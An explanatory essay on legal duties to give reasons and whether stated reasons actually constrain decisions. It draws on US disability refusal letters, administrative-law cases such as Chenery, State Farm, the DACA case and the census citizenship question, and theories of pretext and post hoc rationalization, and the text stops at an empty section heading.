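# Legal duties to give reasons and whether stated reasons constrain real decisions

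## What a duty to give reasons is and what it would mean for it to bind

A duty to give reasons is a legal requirement that a decision-maker state the grounds for a decision to the person affected, a reviewer or the public. Government agencies must give reasons when they refuse a benefit or a permit. Judges give them with most final rulings, US lenders must give them to people they turn down for credit, and an employer facing a discrimination suit must give the court a reason for its decision. One argument for these duties is that officials will decide more carefully if they have to explain their decisions. Sceptics have doubted this for about a century, arguing that people tend to decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

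### One refusal and its letter

Examiners who decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration work from a manual. One chapter, *Personalized Disability Explanation in Initial Denials* (2022), includes a model refusal letter to a rug inspector with a bad back. The only evidence is one doctor's report. The claimant has had surgery for a slipped disc and has no severe muscle weakness or nerve damage. The agency accepts that the claimant can no longer do heavy work, but concludes that light work without frequent bending is still possible. The claimant described 15 years of inspecting rugs as work of that kind, so the agency refuses the claim.

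The stated reason is the ground that the decision-maker gives for the decision: here, that the claimant can still do the old job. An operative reason is a factor that in fact moved the decision, so that changing it could have changed the outcome. To find out whether the old job was operative, one would have to know what the examiner would have done with a slightly different file. Suppose the same claimant, with the same spine, had spent those 15 years loading trucks. An examiner who would then have approved the claim really was moved by the job. Another examiner might have refused the truck loader too, using the manual's second model letter, in which a 52-year-old with arthritis can do none of their past jobs but can do "other work". (The manual tells examiners not to name any such jobs.)

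Three examiners could send the rug inspector's letter, word for word the same, after reaching their decisions in different ways. The first compares the doctor's report with the job description and refuses the claim on that basis. The second has heard from a supervisor that the office is approving too many claims, refuses this one to bring the figure down, and cites the old job because it is a respectable ground. This is pretext, a stated reason offered to hide the operative one. The third dislikes the file within a minute, perhaps because of a gap in the work history, and decides to refuse. While filling in the form, this examiner notices the rug-inspecting job and from then on sincerely believes that it decided the matter. This is post hoc rationalization, a justification produced after the decision that played no part in making it. In all three cases the claimant may be able to inspect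 rugs, so a refusal can be correct even when the reason given for it is a sham.

Courts encounter both problems. Thorlin's *Can Agencies Lie?* discusses the best-known recent case of pretext, in which the Supreme Court upheld a finding that the Commerce Department gave a pretextual explanation for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. When judges speak of post hoc rationalization, they are usually concerned with who gave the reason and when. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that courts may not accept such rationalizations from the lawyers who defend an agency on appeal. *Rejecting Two-Faced Explanations by Agencies* (2021), in The Regulatory Review, describes a more recent example. The Department of Homeland Security announced that the law compelled it to end DACA, a programme protecting some immigrants from removal, and added policy reasons only after that legal conclusion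 was challenged. The Court rejected the added reasons, even though officials may well have held those policy views all along, in which case the reasons were operative.

Even an honest decision letter is written for its reader. The Social Security Administration's *Personalized Disability Explanation Requirements* (2000) sets two basic tests for the letter, which must be legally sufficient and must not offend, and calls for language that someone with a sixth-grade education can follow. Examiners write up their rationale for the decision separately. Some of the letter is stock text. The chart in the agency's *Initial DIB Denial* (2022) matches each internal code for a type of refusal to a numbered paragraph, and two codes, H1 and J1, lead to the same paragraph.

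### Who owes reasons, and to whom

*Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw 2007) distinguishes the reasons officials give upward, to superiors, legislatures and courts; sideways, to colleagues whose cooperation they need; and downward, to the public and to individuals. Superiors and courts can put pressure on an official who fails to explain a decision, but a benefit claimant mostly cannot, which may be why the law gives claimants a right to reasons.

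The general rule for US federal agencies is in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how agencies act and how courts review them. An agency that denies a written request must send "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", according to the text on GovInfo, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. Some claimants are entitled to more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare case, the Supreme Court held that the official deciding after a hearing should state the reasons and the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. Mashaw interprets this requirement as a way to keep the hearing from being a charade. Disability claimants have had a statutory right to a discussion of the evidence and the reasons since July 1, 1981, according to the Social Security Administration's *General* (2000).

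How much an official has to write depends on who will read it. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023) discusses *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which the Secretary of Labor answered a union member's complaint by letter. The Supreme Court thought the letter might suffice as a brief statement under the APA, but the letter failed under the labor statute at issue because a court reading it could not tell whether the Secretary had decided for a forbidden reason "or for no reason at all".

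European Union law formally goes further than American law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the administration's obligation to give reasons as part of a right to good administration. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as letting citizens understand a decision so that they can contest it. English law required less, at least in 2007, when Dobson wrote in *The age of reasons* that public bodies may have no general duty to give reasons where no statute imposes one.

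Private decision-makers owe reasons in narrower circumstances. A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons. A US employer can usually dismiss an employee without explanation, but must state a reason if the employee sues for discrimination and makes a basic initial case. The employee can then challenge that reason, often by pointing to a comparator, a person in a similar position whom the employer treated differently.

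### What a reviewer can do about a bad explanation

Review is the examination of a decision by a court or other body with power to set it aside. The rug inspector can first ask the agency to reconsider, then request a hearing, and then go to court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, courts check, among other things, that an agency's discretionary decisions are reasonable and adequately explained.

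A court that finds the explanation inadequate will often remand the case (send the decision back to the body that made it). It may also vacate the decision, which cancels its legal effect. Vacating is the normal remedy under the APA (Sanders, 2026, *Rethinking the Administrative Remand Rule*), but judges sometimes remand without vacating, which leaves the decision in force while the agency works on its reasons. The Justice Department has argued that courts may set a regulation aside only for the parties who sued. The Supreme Court had not settled this question when the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) was published.

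A claimant who wins a remand may still lose the claim. The agency decides again, and if the only fault was in its explanation, it can refuse again with a better one. Sanders adds that the agency may take unreasonably long over the remand, or that a new president may take office during it and order a change of course.

### Four effects a duty could have

A duty to give reasons binds to the extent that decisions differ from what they would have been without it. It might change the decision, as when an examiner starts writing a refusal, finds that the file does not support one, and approves the claim. It might deter some decisions from being made, because an examiner who dreads writing a difficult letter can leave the claim undecided. It might change only the text, so that the same people get the same answers with better-written explanations. Or it might change nothing, if officials ignore the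 duty or were already doing what it asks.

An invented example shows how hard these effects can be to tell apart. An agency receives 1,000 claims a year. It approves 400 and refuses 600, each with a one-line notice. A panel of experts with unlimited time rereads every file and concludes that all the approvals were right and 120 of the refusals were wrong. The legislature then requires a reasoned letter with every refusal, and the next year the agency receives 1,000 claims just like the previous year's.

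| | Before the duty | Changes the decision | Deters decisions | Changes only the text | Changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 500 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Refused | 600 | 500 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Left undecided | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals as a share of decided claims | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong refusals issued | 120 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Typical refusal letter | one line | one page | one page | one page | one line |

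The columns for changed and deterred decisions have the same refusal rate and the same number of wrong refusals. In the changed column, 100 people who deserved benefits now receive them. In the deterred column, those 100 people are among the 200 still waiting, because examiners put off the refusals they found hardest to justify. A researcher who counted only decided claims would report the same success in both.

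A duty can also bind without improving anything. If a refusal takes an hour to write up and an approval takes no time, tired examiners may approve 100 claims that ought to fail. There would again be 500 approvals and 500 refusals, but all 120 wrong refusals would remain and there would be 100 wrong approvals as well. Decisions can also change without changing the totals. If examiners approve 50 claims they would have refused, and refuse 50 they would have approved, they still end the year with 400 approvals and 600 refusals, and the duty appears to have changed only the text. Detecting this change requires a paired test, in which the same case is run twice, once with a duty to give reasons and once without.

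The bottom row of the table is the easiest to observe and the least informative, because the page-long letter appears in three very different columns. Success in court doesn't settle whether the duty constrains decisions either. Suppose that before the duty, 100 refused claimants sued and judges sent 40 cases back for lack of explanation, and that afterwards they sent back 10. That drop could occur with the same 600 people refused, 120 of them wrongly. Some of the 120 might be worse off, since a persuasive letter may discourage an appeal that would have succeeded.

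A similar puzzle arises with real disability letters. In *Adams v. Harris* (1981), as published by OpenJurist, the court described refusal notices that gave their reasons in "stock paragraphs". The rug inspector's letter, which mentions a slipped disc and 15 years in one job, is plainly better for the person who receives it. But reading the letters cannot establish whether the move to personal letters got any additional claimant paid.

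### Why there is so little to compare

The obvious study would compare decisions made under a duty to give reasons with similar decisions made without one. But Stiglitz (2021) points out in *Empty Reasons?* that courts and agencies give reasons for nearly everything of consequence, which suggests how much they value the practice and also leaves researchers with almost nothing to compare. Disability claims are typical. Every refusal since July 1981 is supposed to include an explanation, so there should be no unexplained refusals from those years.

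Decisions exempt from the duty to give reasons tend to be minor. Judges explain their final rulings but usually not their earlier rulings on evidence. If the explained rulings were sounder, the cause could be the explaining, or judges could be taking more care over important decisions. It is also hard to compare the quality of a ruling on one document with that of a final judgment. The abstract of Stiglitz's 2025 study still described the observational evidence as scant.

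Kevin Stack, a legal scholar writing on the blog Notice & Comment, has urged researchers to study how far reasons constrain officials once they have given them. For example, an agency that has told one rug inspector that light work without frequent bending is manageable may find it awkward to tell the next one something else. A study of single decisions would miss that effect.

There are several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Theory can explain why a duty might work and when it should fail, but not how often either happens. Court rulings show what judges will accept as a reason, though only in disputes that somebody litigated. Experiments can isolate the effect of explaining a decision by randomly assigning people to explain or not, but the stakes are usually low and the task artificial. Field studies of requirements that lawmakers introduced or removed capture real officials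 doing their jobs, but other things may have changed at the same time. The later history of remanded decisions indicates how often a body that has to explain itself again also changes its answer, and excludes decisions that nobody challenged. With AI systems, researchers can run paired tests on a scale that would be impractical with human officials, changing one fact in a case and checking whether the output changes. They can therefore test directly whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually drove the decision.

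## Theories of why stated reasons should or should not constrain decisions

Companies can reward good employees and dismiss bad ones, and voters can remove politicians. These methods don't work on federal judges, and they work poorly on career civil servants, who earn about the same whether their work is good or bad. Stiglitz calls reasons a "currency of accountability" for courts and agencies, which have few other ways to discipline their members. Theorists offer several explanations of how having to state a reason could change a decision, but sceptics reply that officials can find a respectable reason for almost anything.

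### How having to give a reason could change a decision

The simplest explanation of how giving reasons could constrain a decision is that writing makes people think. An examiner who feels sure that a rug inspector can go back to work has to compare the doctor's report with the job description to write the decision letter, and may find that they conflict. Appellate judges say a tentative ruling "won't write" when its reasoning fails during drafting. Writing could change the examiner's decision even if nobody read the letter, but only if the examiner is still willing to change it while writing.

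In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer described a constraint that has more to do with logic than with effort. He observed that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. "You can do light work without frequent bending" is true of thousands of people besides the rug inspector. If it justifies refusing this claim, it should also count towards refusing similar claims from those people, so an examiner who gives this reason has taken a position on future claims. Schauer thought this commitment was real but not absolute, since a later case may have some feature that outweighs it. Still, a careful examiner will want to know what else a reason would justify before signing the letter, and may choose a narrower reason or a different decision. The argument also explains why officials sometimes prefer not to give reasons. A judge who rules on an objection in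 the middle of a trial may be confident about that ruling but not know what rule to adopt for other objections.

Such a commitment constrains an official only if somebody notices when the official breaks it. Lawyers read published opinions and quote them back to the judges who wrote them. Disability claimants don't usually see one another's letters, so an examiner could apply one standard to the rug inspector and another to the next claimant without either claimant knowing.

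Judicial review makes officials face the consequences of a bad reason sooner. The political scientist Martin Shapiro argued in 1992 that a duty to give reasons can grow from a formality into control over the substance of decisions. A court first asks only whether the agency gave a reason. Later it asks whether the reason was good, and so begins to examine the policy itself. Judges can read a doctor's report cited in a refusal, but they have little to examine if the refusal gives no reason.

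Even a reader who cannot overturn a decision can embarrass the person who made it. Stiglitz notes that judges' professional standing often depends on the quality of their reasoning, and expects concern for reputation to strengthen the effects of deliberation and review. Reputation probably matters more to judges who sign their opinions than to an examiner whose only reader is a claimant who lost.

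Jon Elster, a social theorist, argued that even dishonest reasons can constrain people. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of a 1995 essay, Elster (2005) assumes that everyone in a debate is rational and selfish, and asks why they would bother to argue. One answer is that they need to win over listeners who have no stake in the matter and respond only to impartial arguments. Each speaker therefore looks for an impartial argument that leads to the outcome they already want. But an argument that suits its user too well arouses suspicion. If the rich propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, few people will believe that it is for the general good. A cut that leaves out some of the rich and includes some poorer people is easier to defend. The rich then get less than they wanted, an effect Elster calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

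His example from Yale in the 1920s is less comforting. University officials wanted fewer Jewish students but, after a scandal at Harvard, did not want an open quota. They instead adopted a policy of geographical diversity, aimed at reducing admissions from New York. The policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, so the pretext targeted Jewish applicants less precisely than a quota would have, but it was far easier to defend.

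In an earlier essay, *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster discussed a more hopeful possibility, which he associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that people who keep paying lip service to the common good may come to care about it. He acknowledged that this rests on an assumption about psychology. The narrower claim about hypocrisy requires neither that assumption nor candid officials, although legal scholars such as Mathilde Cohen have debated whether judges should be candid. It does require an audience that includes some sincerely impartial people, because otherwise there would be nobody to impress.

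Elster's theory also conflicts with Schauer's on one point. A speaker who wants to disguise their motives has to be consistent. But according to Elster, a speaker who only wants to persuade neutral listeners can appeal to different principles at different times, because the listeners may find an argument good even when they know the speaker is selfish.

### The case that the decision comes first

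The classic sceptics were the legal realists, American lawyers of the early twentieth century who thought formal rules explained much less of what judges did than judicial opinions suggested. Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, argued that judges, like everyone else, start with a rough conclusion and then look for premises to support it. He quoted a judge, Hutcheson, who described brooding over a case until he had a hunch and then looking for rules to justify it. A century earlier, the New York judge James Kent had explained in a private letter that he first saw what justice required and then searched the authorities, where he "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case".

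Frank supported this with a study, by a Professor Tulin, of how courts treated drunk drivers who had run someone over. Courts in Georgia held that such a driver could be guilty of assault with intent to kill, because they treated recklessness as equivalent to intent. Iowa courts required proof of an actual purpose to kill, without which the driver was guilty only of the lesser crime of reckless driving. Although the courts appeared to disagree about the meaning of intent, their different definitions allowed them to give drunk drivers about the same punishment, because Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was much lighter than Iowa's. Frank concluded that the judges had begun with the punishment they wanted. If so, the definition of intent was only the stated reason for a decision actually based on the penalty.

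He thought judges had at least as much freedom with facts as with law. A witness's cough or accent might stir a memory in the judge and affect how much of the testimony the judge believed. Appeal courts hesitate to correct this kind of error because they have only a transcript and didn't see the witness. A trial judge who writes "I did not find the witness credible" has therefore given a reason that is quick to write and very hard to overturn.

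Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), make a similar argument about people in general. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. On this view, people form opinions largely by intuition and use reasoning to defend them, often in anticipation of a challenge. They cite an experiment in which Koriat and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Asking people for reasons in favour of their answer made no difference to their overconfidence, apparently because they were thinking of such reasons anyway. Asking for reasons against it made them much less overconfident. Likewise, an official who must write down only the grounds for a decision may just be recording reasons they would have thought of anyway.

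Having to justify a choice can also change it for the worse. Mercier and Sperber describe a study in which Simonson offered people a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. For some of them, he added a third beer that was no better than the second but cost more. This led more people to pick the second beer, which was clearly a better choice than the third. The effect was stronger when people had to justify their choice, and those who chose this way tended to depart from preferences they had stated earlier. An examiner might similarly choose whichever decision is easier to justify in a letter.

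### When a plausible excuse is unavailable

The two sides partly agree. Frank conceded that a judge who can't find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it, "unless he is arbitrary or mad". He also thought rules helped judges check their hunches, and Kent admitted that a technical rule occasionally embarrassed him. Mercier and Sperber accept that people who look for arguments and find none may become less attached to their opinion. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how often people look for reasons and find none.

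Officials who look for a reason to justify the result they want fail to find one more often than a reader of court reports would guess. Schauer, in *The Interpretation of Statutes*, a chapter of *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), points out that when a statute's words give a clear and sensible answer, people rarely dispute it, and even more rarely go to court. Under his well-known example of a rule against vehicles in a park, a park keeper who wants to admit a friend's pickup truck, loaded for a family picnic, has no good excuse. The same keeper could admit or exclude a bicycle and defend either decision. Frank drew his examples from cases that reached a judge, and those are disproportionately cases like the bicycle, where either decision can be defended. Clear words don't always decide a case, however. The Supreme Court once refused to allow the prosecution of a sheriff for obstructing the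 mail, although he had obstructed it by arresting a mail carrier for murder.

An official's past decisions can also limit the excuses available later. Georgia's courts dealt with the drunk driver by equating recklessness with intent to kill. If they later wanted to treat another reckless defendant leniently, they would have to explain why the equation no longer held. Elster's examples suggest that officials also need a respectable criterion to disguise their aims. Yale could use geography because it picked out roughly the people the university wanted to exclude. An examiner who wants to refuse a claimant whose file matches one approved last week will have trouble finding any criterion that separates the two.

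Whether stated reasons constrain a decision also depends on how closely a reviewer examines them. Mercier and Sperber report that people find flaws much more readily in conclusions they dislike than in their own. In one puzzle, people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Those with a motive to disprove the rule got more than 50 percent right, while every other group got less than 20 percent. This is a good argument for having someone else check an official's reasons, but a reviewer who shares the official's preferences may let weak reasons through, and a hostile one may reject sound ones.

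### A model of the official's choice

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions fit together. Suppose an official prefers an outcome that the file doesn't support, and gains *b* from getting it. Writing a defensible reason for it costs *c* in time and effort. With probability *p* the reason fails review, and the official then suffers a loss *L*, which includes losing the outcome. The official goes ahead when

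*b* > *c* + *pL*.

Let *b* be 10, *c* be 4 and *L* be 20. If *p* is 0.2, the expected cost is 4 + 4 = 8, which is less than *b*, so the official goes ahead and the duty changes only what the official writes. If *p* is 0.4, the expected cost is 4 + 8 = 12, and the official gives up. The expected cost equals *b* when *p* is 0.3.

Officials differ in how much they want their way. This example has 100 officials, with *b* spread evenly between 0 and 20. All 100 go ahead when they have no duty to give reasons. The table shows how many still go ahead when they must explain themselves.

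| Cost of a defensible reason | No review (*p* = 0) | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive (*c* = 4) | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Cheap (*c* = 1) | 95 | 75 | 55 |

The model therefore predicts that a duty will have larger effects where review is more likely to catch a bad reason, and smaller effects where acceptable reasons are easy to write. The table probably understates how much this ease matters, because reasons that are easy to write are often hard to refute. If citing a witness's manner has a cost of 1 for a judge, and appeal courts reject such findings only 5 percent of the time, 90 of the 100 go ahead. Some experiments support the prediction about review. Stiglitz's *Bureaucratic Reasoning* found that having to give reasons strongly deterred people from abusing a position of trust, but mainly when someone reviewed whether the reasons were reasonable.

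Officials can also adapt. An official who wants an outcome worth 10 and faces a *p* of 0.4 might spend 3 more on a good lawyer and bring *p* down to 0.1. The expected cost is then 7 + 2 = 9, which is less than 10, so the official goes ahead with a better letter. Or the official might settle for less, as Elster would expect. At a *p* of 0.2, the full outcome yields 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. A milder version worth 7, with a reason that costs 1 to write and a *p* of 0.1, yields 7 − 1 − 2 = 4. A researcher who counted only complete reversals would miss this change.

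The remedy matters as much as the chance of losing. If a court only remands the decision, losing may add only another 4 for rewriting the explanation. An official who was certain to lose the first round and win the second would still go ahead, since 4 + 4 is less than 10.

The same calculation applies to officials who want the right outcome. A duty to give reasons improves decisions only if good ones are easier to defend than bad ones, or more likely to survive review. If they aren't, officials will abandon sound decisions as readily as unsound ones. Some critics of American administrative law think this has happened because courts and Congress demand so much explanation that agencies struggle to act at all, a problem they call ossification.

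The model leaves out any change of mind that comes from writing, so the theories can be tested against each other. If nobody reviews the reasons and the burden of writing each one is 4, only officials with less than 4 to gain should change course. If many more do so, they are probably thinking harder or worrying about their reputations. Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that such changes will favour whichever outcome is easiest to defend, whether or not it is correct. It also implies that a duty to give reasons will have less effect on people who have already committed to an answer. Psychologists have tested this in experiments that require people to account for their judgments.

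## How courts test the reasons that government agencies give

When an American court reviews an agency's decision, it checks whether the agency gave a reason, whether the agency relied on that reason when it decided, and whether the evidence supports it. Courts rarely ask whether the stated reason was the real one.

### From any conceivable reason to the agency's own

Under the APA, an agency that issues a regulation must include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, describe how little this once required. In 1935 the Supreme Court had said that a regulation would stand if anyone could reasonably conceive of facts to support it. A government lawyer could therefore think up a justification years later, even if nobody at the agency had ever believed it. Federal courts were still reviewing regulations this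 way in the 1960s.

Judges then began to insist that an agency have a good justification for a regulation when it adopts it. They borrowed this requirement from a 1943 case about a utility company's shares. Agencies responded by writing explanations to answer any question a judge might raise later. Shapiro and Murphy call these explanations "impenetrable".

### The Chenery cases

The Federal Water Service Corporation owned water, gas and electricity companies in thirteen states. In 1937 its managers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a plan to reorganise it. While the Commission considered this and later plans over the next three years, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's roughly 159,000 preferred shares on the open market. Under the fourth plan, their preferred shares would have become more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock.

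The Commission would not allow this. It approved the plan only after an amendment required the managers to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 percent interest, while other preferred shareholders received new stock. It accepted that the managers had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price. Its stated reason was that it was merely applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

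*SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943) found that courts had laid down no such principle. The Commission's lawyers also argued that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that an agency with long experience of reorganisations could see the danger in letting them trade. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, thought the Commission might be entitled to act on that ground but had not done so. A court had to judge the order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based", so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

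Appeal courts are more forgiving of lower courts than of agencies. They uphold a correct judgment even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter justified treating agencies differently on the ground that Congress had given some choices to the agency alone, so a judge who supplied the missing policy reason would be making the agency's choice for it. Stack (2007) points out that courts also uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and argues that distrust of agency lawyers cannot fully explain why agencies get stricter treatment.

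Suppose the agency refuses the rug inspector's claim because the inspector can still do the old job, and a court finds that the job involved constant bending. Under the rule, the government's lawyer cannot defend the refusal by arguing in court that the inspector could do some other job.

After the utility company's managers won, the Commission heard no new evidence, as the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities and Exchange Com'n* records, and in February 1945 it refused them again. This time it relied on its own experience, reasoning that managers could influence dividends, accounts and the share price during a reorganisation, and that nobody could realistically prove whether they had done so selfishly. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, holding that the Commission's earlier legal mistake had not given the managers a right to the profits.

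Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Frankfurter. He complained that the decision made judicial review "a hopeless formality", and mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's accumulated experience when the Commission had never faced the problem before.

Ten years after the first plan, the managers had won a Supreme Court case and still lost their profits. The duty to give reasons had changed only the Commission's written explanation. It is hard to say whether the new explanation was more honest, and the Court did not need to know. The commissioners may have worried about managers' control from the start but cited court decisions because that seemed safer. Or they may have adopted the argument after losing, since it closely resembles the one their lawyers made in the first appeal. If so, a post hoc rationalization became acceptable once the Commission itself had signed it.

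Frankfurter had foreseen part of this. Nine days before the first ruling, he agreed in a letter to the Chief Justice that a general SEC rule against such trading would have produced "a totally different situation" (Frankfurter, 1943). But he preferred to convey this "by innuendo", because the Commission might take an explicit statement as an invitation to issue such a rule.

### What counts as a good enough reason

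The leading case on the quality of an agency's explanation is about car safety. A federal regulation required manufacturers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Regulators had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers chose automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the requirement. It reasoned that it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in seatbelt use, because so many people would detach the belts.

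In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected this explanation. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but "not one sentence" of its statement discussed doing so. Lawyers defending the decision mentioned the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash, but under *Chenery* the Court could not accept reasons that the agency had not given when it made the decision.

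The justices found the question of automatic belts closer. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts had used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency doubted that ordinary buyers would behave the same way, partly because the surveyed cars would not start with the belt undone. The Court left that judgment to the agency. But it criticised the agency for overlooking that an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so people who wore seatbelts only sometimes might start wearing them all the time.

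According to the Court, an explanation is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or contradicted its own evidence. The same is true if the explanation is too implausible to be attributed to expertise or a difference of opinion. A judge can apply all these tests without knowing why the official actually made the decision, and so would accept a pretext that fits the evidence and reject an honest explanation that leaves out an important step.

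Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, agreed that the agency had to explain why it had given up on airbags, but added that it could keep its decision if it found a rational explanation. Although the agency had explained the decision in terms of seatbelt use, he observed that its change of mind seemed to be related to the election of a new president. He considered this a perfectly reasonable basis for looking again at the costs and benefits.

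### Reasons that arrive late

*Chenery* lets an agency change its reasons by deciding again, and the DACA case raised the question of whether it could change them without doing so. Some 700,000 people had used the DACA programme, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). The acting head of Homeland Security ended the programme in September 2017, saying it was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge had found that explanation inadequate, a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo that added policy reasons.

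Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the department could either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. Nielsen had kept the old decision but given different reasons for it, so the Court disregarded the new reasons. It then set aside the original decision, partly because the department had not considered how much people had come to rely on the programme.

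According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memo and that the memo reasonably explained the decision. The head of the department had signed the memo, whereas in *Chenery* and *State Farm* the reasons given after the decision came from lawyers in court. On this view, Roberts was making the department issue a new decision only to repeat reasons it had already published.

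Shapiro and Murphy had already made a broader case for relaxing the ban. They would let an agency defend a regulation with later reasons, as long as those reasons rest on information the public had a chance to comment on. Agencies could then write shorter explanations, and courts would strike down fewer sensible regulations over easily repaired faults. They add that judges already accept late reasons, in effect, whenever they remand without vacating.

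The proposal's obvious drawback is that it would make it easier for agencies to decide first and look for reasons afterwards. In the previous section's model, it lowers *c*, the cost of a defensible reason. The public comment requirement limits the damage, but it ensures only that the public has seen the information, not that the agency relied on it.

Bagley (2017), in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, suggests a different reform, in which courts would ask whether a mistake in an agency's explanation affected its decision before sending the decision back. The APA requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", which Bagley interprets as an instruction to overlook harmless mistakes. Yet courts usually send a badly explained decision back without asking this question, and the Supreme Court did not use the provision to decide an agency case until 2007. The question is close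 to asking whether the faulty reason was operative, since a judge would have to consider what the agency would have done without it. Judges traditionally refuse to guess, out of respect for the agency's authority, so their rulings seldom reveal whether a bad reason made any difference.

### The citizenship question

In March 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. Schwartz and Hayes (2019), in *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census*, explain that Ross gave only one reason, which was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. That law forbids practices that dilute the votes of minorities. The Census Bureau, part of Ross's department, preferred to use existing government records and predicted that the question would reduce response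 rates among noncitizen households by 5.1 percent.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices held that the decision passed the ordinary tests, because Ross had considered the Census Bureau's evidence and could reasonably disagree with it. Roberts then joined the other four justices in ruling against Ross, because the evidence of how he made the decision did not match his explanation for it.

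That evidence showed that Ross began taking steps to add the question about a week after taking office. Nothing in the files from that period mentioned the Voting Rights Act. The department's director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as part of the job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security, and then the Justice Department's immigration office, to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. When both attempts failed, the director asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request.

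Commerce staff eventually suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General personally. The division's December 2017 letter drew heavily on material from Ross's own staff and advisers. The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data the department said it needed. Roberts concluded that the voting rights rationale "seems to have been contrived".

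Courts seldom see a file like this. Roberts restated the usual rule that judges consider only the agency's explanation and its official record, because investigating officials' motives intrudes on another branch of government. They may look further only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". This is hard for challengers to show, since the best proof of bad faith is usually in files they are not allowed to see. In this case, Ross helped them by filing an extra memo soon after the lawsuits began, at the Justice Department's urging. It disclosed that Commerce had asked whether the Justice Department would make the request. The trial judge ordered Commerce to complete the record, which added more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Roberts thought the judge had been too quick to order further evidence from outside the record, but held that the new documents largely justified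 that order in the end.

Even with such a file, a challenger usually needs to show more than a hidden motive. Roberts accepted that officials may arrive with a policy in mind, ask lawyers to find support for it, and have political reasons they never mention. A court can't reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. Ross lost because the only reason he gave appeared to have played almost no part in his decision.

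Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. For example, the director who approached immigration officials might simply have expected the data to be useful for immigration policy too. Thomas would have required proof that the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision. That test is much easier for the government to pass than one requiring it to show that the reason was operative, since a minor consideration can play a part in a decision without being enough to change it.

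Thomas also warned that opponents of almost any major policy could now allege pretext. One example was the 2015 regulation on open access to the internet, which a dissenting member of the Federal Communications Commission said the agency had adopted only because President Obama told it to. The warning has some force, because politicians often choose a policy before their officials write the justification. But the ruling leaves agencies an easy defence, because pretext is much harder to prove when an official gives three reasons, one of them sincere, than it was in Ross's case.

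The Court didn't hold that the question itself was unlawful, so Ross could have tried again with a real reason. But the ruling came on June 27, 2019, and the government had said it had to finalise the form by the end of that month. On July 2 the Justice Department announced that the form would not include the question. President Trump then said the effort would continue, but on July 11 he gave it up and told agencies to supply existing citizenship records instead, which was roughly what the Census Bureau had recommended. The ruling changed the outcome, although a department with another year might have reached the same decision again with a new reason, as the SEC did after *Chenery*.

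### Findings of pretext in 2025

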